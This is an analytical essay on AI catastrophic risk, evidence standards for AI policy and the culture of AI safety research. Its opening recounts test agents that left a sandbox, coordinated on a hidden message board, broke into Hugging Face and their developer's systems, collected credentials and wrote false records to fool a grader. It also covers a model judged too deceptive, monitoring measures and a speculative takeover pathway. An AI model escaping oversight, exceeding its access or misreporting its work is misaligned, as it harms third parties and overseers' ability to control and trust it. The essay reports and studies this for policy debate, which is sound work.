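| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal service that they all use |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices |
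| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but the staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service. Security staff rebuild it, which happens to erase the agents' messages, and testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face passwords that people had left exposed online, and break into the company's servers |
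| 13–19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own research systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | An alarm leads OpenAI to its own agents. It stops the tests, tells Hugging Face and makes its role public |

At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examined what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two organisations counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. The agents sent one another about 70,000 messages.

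OpenAI initially said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The outside investigators found that the agents could already produce correct answers by cheating. But the agents expected an automatic grader to check how they had reached those answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

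Hard tasks were the main trigger for this. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for working around broken or missing tools in ways nobody intended, which probably strengthened the habit.

Some agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and left. Another had doubts about attacking an outside company, but went ahead after a different agent posted a message that appeared to authorise it.

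#### Damage and response

The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. At OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first statement that the agents also used other people's accounts on four more online services. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models and datasets, and the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seem to relate to hacking tests. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

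Hugging Face noticed the attack first, helped by an AI system that sorts its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its passwords and told the police. The company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used an open-weight model instead. The blocked requests give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that restricting powerful AI also hampers defenders.

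OpenAI took about a week longer to learn what had happened. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI then locked away the research model and, according to its *Path to Astra*, paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It delayed one large training run until 28 August. It now requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level uses tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents for reporting that a task is broken, or for stopping.

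### A lapse in supervision or an early loss of control?

Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* gives the first reading. The security company points out that human hackers already used most of the agents' methods. The agents' ability to choose and combine these methods by themselves, at great speed and over several days, was new. Recorded Future accepts that OpenAI may have needed to switch off some safeguards to measure the models' abilities, but argues that it should then have compensated with stricter isolation, limits on computing power and an automatic shutdown. On this reading, the attack supports the reliability side, because any good safety engineer would have asked for these measures.

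OpenAI's findings support much of this. The company already had software that monitored models' reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce attempts to break into its infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

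Those results benefit from hindsight, since OpenAI had used what it learned from this attack to improve its monitoring. An alarm also went off on 27 June, and people decided to carry on. This kind of monitoring works only while agents write down their plans, as these did very frankly.

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, treats the attack as something to expect and learn from. It compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that got out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The student meant no harm, and the incident led to the first national team for computer emergencies. The phrase "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that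 even perfect management can't prevent every failure in a complex system.

Perrow's theory is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary safety practice would have prevented the attack. If such accidents are bound to happen, better supervision will make them rarer but won't prevent them all. Perrow concluded that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. The foundation prefers to learn from accidents, which is sensible as long as they stay as small as this one.

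Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the outside investigation, considers the Hugging Face attack an early case of loss of control. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but the investigation found large teams working on projects that outlasted any one agent's run. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what the agent had done. The agents meant these records to deceive the automatic grader, but people would have read the same transcripts.

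Cotra says the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" from the simple cheating of early 2026 to a full takeover. Cotra thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the company's security. As staff handed more work to AI, the group might gain control of the company, and later of governments and armed forces that had come to depend on the company's systems.

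The "50%" is only an impression, and nobody knows whether the remaining steps are harder than the ones already taken. One reader of the essay listed ways AI might physically defeat people, from robots to biological weapons, and doubted that most would be available within six months. Another reader thought Cotra's forecast covered only the first step, the hidden copies.

The two readings are compatible, because misalignment could lead the agents to cause harm and poor supervision could let them continue. OpenAI had asked them to solve a test, and nobody told them to attack another company. Recorded Future is right that this doesn't require a humanlike wish for power. But OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. Theorists of AI risk have long predicted that agents with very different goals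 would try to gain resources, because resources help with almost any goal.

OpenAI accepts both readings. It lists its supervision failures in detail and also calls the attack a "warning shot" for loss of control.

### How much of the path to catastrophe has anyone seen?

The attack on Hugging Face was unusually serious, but similar incidents had happened before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

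OpenAI soon had another warning. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model fell short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was too deceptive and too ready to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within its authority and another of whether it reported its actions accurately.

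A month before, OpenAI had said that it was training its models to stay within their permissions on long tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra's results suggest that progress on this is uneven. OpenAI did find the problem before any customer had the model, which shows that testing can work. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. But checks before release would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that attacked it.

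The table sets out the main steps in a takeover of the kind Cotra describes, with the public evidence for each.

| Step | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents pursue aims that nobody gave them | Seen many times, at several companies |
| Agents that should be separate work together | Seen on a large scale in July 2026 |
| They get out of a test environment and into other systems | Seen at several companies |
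| They conceal what they are doing | Seen, though the July agents were trying to fool a grader and not people |
| They keep a lasting hidden presence inside an AI company | Not seen |
| They influence how the company trains later models | Not seen |
| They gain power over governments or armed forces | Not seen |

Before 2026, one could fairly describe most of the first four steps as stories or results from artificial experiments, but that is no longer true. The last three are still conjecture, and the step from controlling computers to controlling people is the least clear. So researchers know only part of a mechanism for extinction or permanent loss of control.

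The mechanism is clearer for catastrophes that people could recover from, such as a cyberattack on a country's power grid. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the July agents soon. An attacker could use such a model to cause harm even if it were not misaligned.

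### Doubts about the pace of progress

Many forecasts of catastrophe assume that AI will soon be able to do years of human work by itself. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks companies' own data contradict this. Forecasters often rely on a chart from METR that estimates the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. A model with an "80% horizon" of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that would take a person an hour.

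*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these forecasts with data published by OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their employees' real work. For the same models, extrapolations from METR's chart gave 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, was more than 110 times too high. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would put the real horizon at about 12 minutes. Naam also found that the gap grew between June and October.

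Naam blames the tests more than the forecasters. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and real work can seldom be marked that way. METR acknowledges the problem and has been working on better tests.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Naam had almost no data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead, and some real requests may be impossible. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach the 80% threshold. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would fall short, and its 80% horizon would be zero.

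Even if Naam's figures are exactly right, they are less reassuring about loss of control than about jobs. An employer wants work that is right the first time, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face could fail repeatedly. Recorded Future notes that most of their roughly 17,600 recovered actions achieved nothing, but a few successful sequences were enough. Agents that could be trusted with only 12 minutes of office work may still be dangerous if hundreds of them can keep trying for days.

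Narayanan doubts a different part of the forecasts, the idea that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human intelligence. Narayanan wrote the September 2026 note in response to a chart from Anthropic that showed AI doing more and more of the company's work, which some people took as a sign of a coming "intelligence explosion". Narayanan thinks they had skipped several steps:

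- A person can delegate a task to AI and still have to supervise it, so delegating a task doesn't automate it.
- Automating every task in a job leaves the work between the tasks, which is hard to define but essential.
- Automating a whole process may produce more output without faster progress.
- Faster progress doesn't mean that AI is improving itself without people.
- Even AI that improved itself could run into limits outside its control, and so never become superintelligent.

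Narayanan's main precedent is software companies. In 2025 many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would increase enormously and programmers would lose their jobs. Many teams that have since reached that point release software moderately faster and still need programmers, and it isn't clear that users are much better off. Narayanan expects a similar pattern in research. Individual scientists have been getting more productive for years while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and AI could make this worse if everyone gets similar ideas from similar models.

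This is a good argument against inferring an explosion from a chart of automated tasks. It is weaker evidence about AI research, where the product is a better AI that can help build the next one. Naam mentions that METR looked at Anthropic's internal data in November and found that the company's models were speeding up AI progress, although Anthropic made METR remove the most important evidence from the published version. Outsiders therefore know there is some effect but can't judge its size.

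Naam and Narayanan give good reasons to expect superintelligence later than many forecasters do, but those reasons don't show that catastrophic risk is a fantasy. The agents attacked Hugging Face without an intelligence explosion, and a criminal with a strong hacking model wouldn't need one either.

### What probabilities do people give?

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who still works at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also said the company was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Geoffrey Hinton called the estimate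 "not unreasonable" on British television. The same month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

These people know the technology well, but they aren't a representative sample. People who fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, and researchers who resign in protest get more news coverage than those who stay. Surveys avoid some of this bias, but the best-known ones are several years old.

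Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10% when the question was only about such disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. The second probability should not be higher than the first, because it covers only some of the same disasters.

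For *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a tournament in 2022 in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) debated the risks for months and still disagreed at the end.

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger (2026) | AI kills everyone within ten years | Over 10% |
| AI researchers, median (2023) | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no deadline | 5% |
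| AI specialists in the tournament, median (2022) | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, median (2022) | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

The disagreement is even wider than it looks, because Hubinger's estimate covers only a decade. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be more than half. But Hubinger may well expect the danger to be concentrated in the next few years, in which case the total would be lower.

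Superforecasters have a better general record than AI specialists, but neither group has a record of predicting extinctions. Both groups also underestimated AI. In 2022 neither expected it to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Forecasters who expected slow progress had less reason to worry about extinction this century, so their estimates of the risk might be higher today. But their error about the Olympiad doesn't show that their extinction estimates were wrong.

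#### Ball's objection

The science writer Philip Ball thinks that arguing over such numbers already concedes too much. He argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. Stories about intelligent machines had prepared the public to believe the industry, he says, and journalists and politicians rarely know how to challenge technologists. Companies could therefore present their leaders as geniuses whose inventions are so brilliant that they are dangerous, and technical progress as a law of nature that nobody can stop.

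Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation caused such alarm when the warnings were many years old, and that so few reporters asked what the claims were based on. Most assumed that people who build AI must know best. The linguist Emily Bender has made a similar complaint about how journalists decide who counts as an expert.

Ball is right that training a language model doesn't make anyone an expert on human extinction. Knowing how a model works is little help in predicting how governments, armies and power companies would respond to a crisis, and any estimate of extinction risk also depends on their response. Companies may also benefit when people believe their products are immensely powerful.

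But the source of a claim doesn't show whether it is true. Nick Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the argument from outside the companies, and Hinton left Google so he could speak more freely. The strongest new evidence is an actual intrusion. Hugging Face found the intruders on its own servers and published its account before it knew that they came from OpenAI, so even a reader who distrusts everything AI companies say about the future can take it seriously.

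#### Is any of these probabilities usable?

None of the estimates in the table comes from a record of similar events, so the probability of an AI catastrophe is still speculative. But the estimates may be good enough for some decisions. Under either Hubinger's estimate or the superforecasters', a research programme that removed a thousandth of the risk would save more lives in expectation than the reliability programme in the earlier example.

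Better records could narrow the range. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to log every case of agents misbehaving and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including how training had produced the behaviour. Forecasters could use these logs to work out how often agents escape, how long they go unnoticed and whether new safeguards help. The logs would give them data on the early steps towards a loss of control, but not on the last ones.

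## Should AI governance follow the evidence standards of Western science?

Before a drug company can sell a medicine, it has to run trials and let people outside the company examine the results. People who put reliability first want governments to hold both AI and warnings about AI to the same standard. The strongest version of their argument is that rules work, and the public accepts them, when they rest on open publication, measurement, replication, peer review and standards that engineers have tested. They argue that forecasts of catastrophe fall short because nobody can repeat the event, measure its rate or check the forecaster's method.

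*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses the sociologist Robert Merton's account of what makes science trustworthy. In this account, scientists share their findings, judge a claim by its method and not by who made it, keep their own interests out of the result, and subject every claim to organised doubt. By these norms, a famous researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction deserves only as much weight as the reasoning behind it supports.

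### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor expand on their objection to probabilities of AI catastrophe in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster with no past cases to count can sometimes use theory instead. For example, nobody has seen a huge asteroid hit Earth, but forecasters can estimate how often this happens from thousands of observed small impacts and the relationship between an asteroid's size and its frequency. No such theory exists for extinction by AI, so forecasters have only their own judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the high end of the AI specialists' estimates was at least 100 times the low end of the superforecasters'.

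A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of very rare events are accurate. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second knows it too but never reports a figure below 1%. The second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

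This argument is strong for tiny risks but weaker for the estimates people dispute. By the same formula, about ten thousand forecasts would be enough under the first scoring rule to expose someone who never gives a probability below 10%. That is more than most forecasters make in a lifetime, but a group could make that many together.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies or academics using such forecasts, but they do object to governments using them to restrict people. If a government bans open-weight models, for example, many small companies lose a tool they rely on, and an expert guess of 5% is a poor explanation to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

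One reader of the essay replied that, because the risk is uncertain, a government should also ask whether its policies would be good enough if the risk turned out to be high. The same reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast, with no better record to support it.

### What supporters of evidence-based policy want

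In 2024, 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Narayanan, called for AI policy to follow scientific understanding. They wrote that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before a government commits to a drastic policy. In 2025, they and three others made a fuller set of proposals.

The 2025 proposals start from the fact that "evidence" means different things in different fields. Health officials usually want trials or observations of patients, while economic officials also accept theory and forecasts. The group then uses the *International AI Safety Report* to sort risks by how much is known about them. Scams, sexual images made without consent, bias, privacy violations and unreliable answers already do harm. In mid-2025, there was only partial evidence for large job losses, AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. The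 attack on Hugging Face has since added a good deal of evidence on hacking and loss of control.

The group does not tell governments to wait for the rest. It wants them to speed up the supply of evidence:

- Companies should test models before release, and outside testers should say who paid them and how much access they had.
- Large developers should disclose more about their safety practices to the public as well as to governments.
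- Public bodies should monitor harm after release, for which they would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and who must report it.
- The law should protect researchers who break a company's terms of service in good faith to find dangerous flaws. Some 350 researchers and campaigners had asked for this in an open letter.
- Governments should strengthen defences that are useful with or without AI, such as checks by firms that sell biological materials.

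They also recommend "if-then" agreements. People who disagree about whether a danger will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does, because anyone who thinks it will never appear loses nothing by agreeing. For instance, they might decide now that if tests show a model can break out of a company's network without help, the company must stop using it until outside experts have checked the repairs.

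The high standard of evidence applies to drastic measures, and it does not require proof of catastrophe before any action. The disagreement is mostly about which measures are drastic.

### How a high bar can backfire

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, criticise the 2024 statement and politicians who made similar arguments. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an AI safety bill partly because it dealt with dangers that nobody had yet observed. Casper and colleagues argue that a government which waits for evidence may never get it, though they don't object to evidence itself.

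Companies hold much of the evidence about how AI systems fail. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes sent its users angry messages and threats. The company fixed the problem but never published an explanation of the cause. Lawyers advise firms to be careful about putting dangers in writing, since an engineer's worried email can help the other side in court. If no rule makes a company record failures, a lack of recorded failures is only weak evidence that its systems are safe.

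Researchers also study what is easy to study. They can quickly find out whether a chatbot makes openly hostile remarks about an ethnic group, but detecting subtler bias in how it describes people takes more work, and measuring how that bias affects society takes even more. Past success can mislead researchers too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth launch.

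Critics also point to researchers' financial ties to industry. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a study of a few leading universities in which 88% of the AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 statement had company ties that it did not disclose, though the 2025 proposals do list such ties. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's, and print quotations from the two debates side by side to show how hard they are to tell apart.

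The comparison with tobacco companies is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show that the 17 are wrong. Tobacco companies hid strong evidence that smoking kills. Nobody has equally strong evidence about AI catastrophe, though AI companies certainly know more about their models' misbehaviour than they have published.

#### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls* distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, limit what a company may make or sell. Process rules, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet, govern how it operates. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules supply the missing evidence.

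Simple arithmetic supports requiring less evidence for cheaper rules. If a rule costs K and would prevent a loss of L if the danger is real, it is worth having when the probability of the danger is above K/L. Suppose a duty to report incidents costs $10 million and could prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. The duty is worth having if the chance that the danger is real is above 1 in 1,000. A ban that costs $5 billion and could prevent the same disaster would be worth having only if that chance were above one half. People who disagree about the probability might still agree that it is above 1 in 1,000. However, this calculation overstates the reporting rule's value, because a report prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it.

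Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind. Developers would register their most advanced systems even if they never meant to release them, commission outside risk assessments, explain how they could shut a system down, and report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers. In the paper's February 2025 comparison of governments, the European Union met nine goals in full and China met three. The United States and Britain met one each, by having a government institute that studies AI risks.

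Casper and colleagues expect companies to object that the information might lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen because the information persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy should work. A more serious worry is that companies will fill in the forms without looking very hard for problems. Casper and colleagues would let courts compare a company's records with those of its competitors, so that careless companies would risk losing a lawsuit.

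#### Who has to prove what?

The effect of a high standard of evidence depends on who has to meet it. A drug company must show that a medicine is acceptably safe before selling it, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. A government that applied the standards of medicine or aviation to AI would therefore be stricter with developers, even about disasters that have never happened.

Navaie argues that researchers should treat every claim that an AI system is safe as false, and demand stronger evidence the worse and less reversible a failure would be. Navaie uses aviation's one-in-a-billion target only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable accident records and AI systems keep changing.

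Ordinary tests can't rule out very rare failures, so developers could release almost nothing powerful if they had to prove safety beyond doubt, but they could release almost anything if critics had to prove danger to the same standard. Navaie's more modest proposal would require researchers to document their safety claims well enough for outsiders to check and dispute them, without anyone certifying that a system is safe.

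### Would looser standards help?

Someone who expects a catastrophe soon may feel that science is too slow and that governments should listen to the best arguments available. In a 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a writer who takes existential risk from AI very seriously explains why this could go badly.

The essay compares science to a court. Judges exclude rumours, even though some are true, because a court that admitted them would convict more innocent people. Science similarly ignores some arguments that later turn out to be right. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, 94 years before the first report of the UN's climate panel. But the essay predicts that if governments stopped requiring scientific evidence, the most likely result would be "vaccine bans and other destructive crackpottery" rather than thoughtful rules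 for AI.

The essay also says that these cautious norms could get people killed, because AI changes faster than anyone can study it. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial and found that AI tools seemed to slow experienced programmers down a little. Its attempt to test newer tools failed because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of doing their normal tasks without AI. The essay still expresses hope that researchers can agree on enough facts in time to support serious technical standards, since AI agents now provide plenty to study.

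In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says that applying decision theory to so much uncertainty about AI leads to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against grave harm before anyone has proved it. But opponents of vaccines use the same principle, and they too can describe a terrible, irreversible harm that nobody has completely ruled out.

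A government can avoid this by keeping strict standards for what it believes while acting on less than full proof. It could tell the public that agents have already escaped from tests and attacked another company, that nobody knows how much further this could go, and that a reporting rule is cheap. It would not claim that scientists have established a 10% risk of extinction. The vaccine campaigner has no comparable record of incidents, and decades of trials contradict the campaigner's claims.

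### How the AI safety field produces knowledge

Many of the best-known arguments about AI catastrophe first appeared on web forums, and some have never been peer reviewed. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, studies the community behind these arguments. Much of that community grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The community's members develop and spread ideas through forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, which also bring in new members. A student might read the forums, take a job at an AI company because of them, and later advise officials.

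*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article in the magazine Transformer, describes a field in which researchers, donors and company staff often know each other well and, in a few cities, share offices and homes. To join the Alignment Forum, where many of them publish, a researcher first has to win the trust of existing members. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers to the field ignore earlier work and rediscover known methods. The article's criticism is more credible because Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also one of the field's largest donors, and has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

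Some researchers fear that studies of "scheming" by AI models will repeat the mistakes of the scientists who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago. Those scientists wanted the apes to talk, which made it easy to read too much into the apes' behavior. People who already expect AI to turn against its makers could similarly read too much into a model's transcripts.

Inside AI companies, the pressure is often towards reassurance. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that legal and communications staff went through papers looking for anything unflattering. A former researcher at the company said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Readers therefore have reason to expect some bias towards alarm in work funded by worried donors and towards reassurance in what companies publish.

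#### The field's defence

Researchers defend these habits mainly because they save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also poor, because reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some use ChatGPT to write their reviews. Most machine-learning researchers, whatever their subject, now post papers online before peer review.

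Informal criticism can work well. Outside readers found a wrong formula in the first draft of the Princeton reliability tests, and *The Hot Mess of AI* revised its summary in response to criticism online. In both cases the researchers had published enough for outsiders to find the problem, which seems to matter more than whether a journal was involved.

Peer review also doesn't guarantee good arguments. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 papers on existential risk from AI that, unlike the forum posts, had passed peer review, and found many bold claims with little support. Several papers assumed that machines will become conscious. Hardly any discussed the chips, money and politics that a runaway AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues are open critics of this literature, and they collected the papers in September 2024, before most of the current evidence about agents existed.

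A government that accepted only peer-reviewed research on AI safety would learn a lot about test scores, but not much about catastrophes or about what deployed systems do to people. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how the field treats harm to Black communities, examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. About 72% dealt with looking inside models, attacking them in tests or training them to behave, and almost none dealt with catastrophic risks. Automatic scores were the basis for 93.8% of the papers, compared with 68.5% of papers on AI ethics. Few used evidence from the people and places where AI is in use. These gaps should trouble people who put reliability first as much as those who put catastrophic risk first.

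#### Checking each other's results

In a pilot study, Navaie looked for good scientific practice in ten papers on alignment. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, and four reported how the system performed in the worst case. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attack on its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%, which would still be a minority.

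*An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), by Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, announces a peer-reviewed journal for alignment research. They plan to pay reviewers, name them, and publish their guide to each paper's intended readers and weaknesses alongside it. They eventually want to publish papers about a month after submission, which would answer the complaint about speed. But the journal will focus on theory at first and will not accept experimental replications, which Navaie found missing.

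### Are these norms Western?

Hardly anyone who defends these norms calls them Western. Transformer does so in passing, when it mentions the peer review, credentials and years of training that slow down "other fields of Western science". Narayanan and Kapoor, the 17 researchers, and Casper and colleagues all argue about science without using the word. Others use "Western" as a criticism. Bareis and colleagues, for example, mention critics who apply it to the mechanical view of intelligence held by people who want to speed up AI.

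Scientific standards of evidence are only partly Western in origin. Hiscott notes that the idea of testing claims by observation appears in texts from ancient civilisations, and that the Scientific Revolution in 16th- and 17th-century Europe turned it into a formal method. Journals and peer review also developed largely in Europe and North America. But one of Merton's norms is that a claim's origin has no bearing on whether it is true. If a laboratory in Nairobi repeats an experiment from Boston and proves it wrong, its result counts as much as one from Boston.

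Other traditions differ more about who should be accountable. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) discusses Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are who they are through their relationships with others. Western rules usually hold an individual responsible. Rules based on Ubuntu might also give a community oversight of an AI agent. At a hospital, a local council might answer for the AI assistant instead of one manager. The council would still need someone to count how many of the assistant's summaries leave out an allergy.

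Culture has more influence on what researchers choose to measure. Casper and colleagues give the example of India, which has caste, religious conflict and 22 official languages, while Western discussions of fairness often concentrate on race and gender. A bias test from California could be open, carefully designed and easy to repeat, and still miss the discrimination that matters most in Chennai.

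#### How Chinese and other writers rank the risks

The journalist Jan Krikke, in Asia Times, contrasts Western alarm about superintelligence with a calmer China, where Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions supposedly lead people to see technology as an extension of human order. Krikke is a Western commentator, and his contrast is too simple. Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that the leading Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang met Bengio and Stuart Russell in Venice in 2024 to discuss AI safety. He likens such meetings to those where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

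Other Chinese publications sound closer to the reliability side. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance funded by the Chinese state, describes risks ranging from attacks on models and privacy breaches to bias, and calls for better ways to measure them. *How humans can control risks arising from AI* (2025), a *China Daily* commentary reprinted in the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, goes further. It says that nobody can certify current AI the way engineers certify lifts and aeroplanes, and that existing safety principles, strictly applied, would keep it out of critical uses. It calls for global technical standards, with China playing an active part, and blames American officials and large technology companies for resisting them. In this account, China might have to defend strict engineering standards against the West.

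Official rules don't fall into clear groups either. The February 2025 comparison by Casper and colleagues found that China already required developers to register models and label AI-generated content, while the United States did not. South Korea also had a registration rule, and Brazil required developers to assess risks and report incidents. A country could adopt any of these rules whether it worried more about faulty software or superintelligence.

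In Inquirer's *AI’s greatest risk* (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing doubts that ranking risks is a purely scientific matter anywhere, and argues that each power defines AI risk to suit itself. The United States talks about existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes its own companies indispensable. Europe talks about trustworthy AI, which suits its experience as a regulator. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. The scholar would let different systems of governance compete to see which works best, instead of looking for a single framework.

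That could work well for hospital software, since a failure in one country would do little harm in another and everyone could learn from it. It would work badly for an agent that escapes from one country's data centre into another's, or for a model that helps someone start a pandemic. For those dangers governments need some common standard, which would have to include at least the following:

- a shared definition of an incident, so that a report from Shanghai means the same as one from San Francisco
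- testers from several countries with real access to the models, because no government will rely on a test that only its rival has seen
- freedom for each country to add tests for its own languages and social divisions
- agreement that a developer whose system could harm people abroad has to answer questions from abroad

### Rules for uses and rules for models

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by what they can do, according to the European Parliament's summary, *AI Act* (2025).

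The duties for "high-risk" systems are close to what the reliability side wants. They cover listed uses, such as software that helps decide who receives public benefits. These systems must perform consistently and be accurate and robust enough for their purpose. Providers must state how accurate their systems are, and people must be able to oversee them. If these rules had existed earlier, they would have applied to a system like the one in the Dutch benefits scandal.

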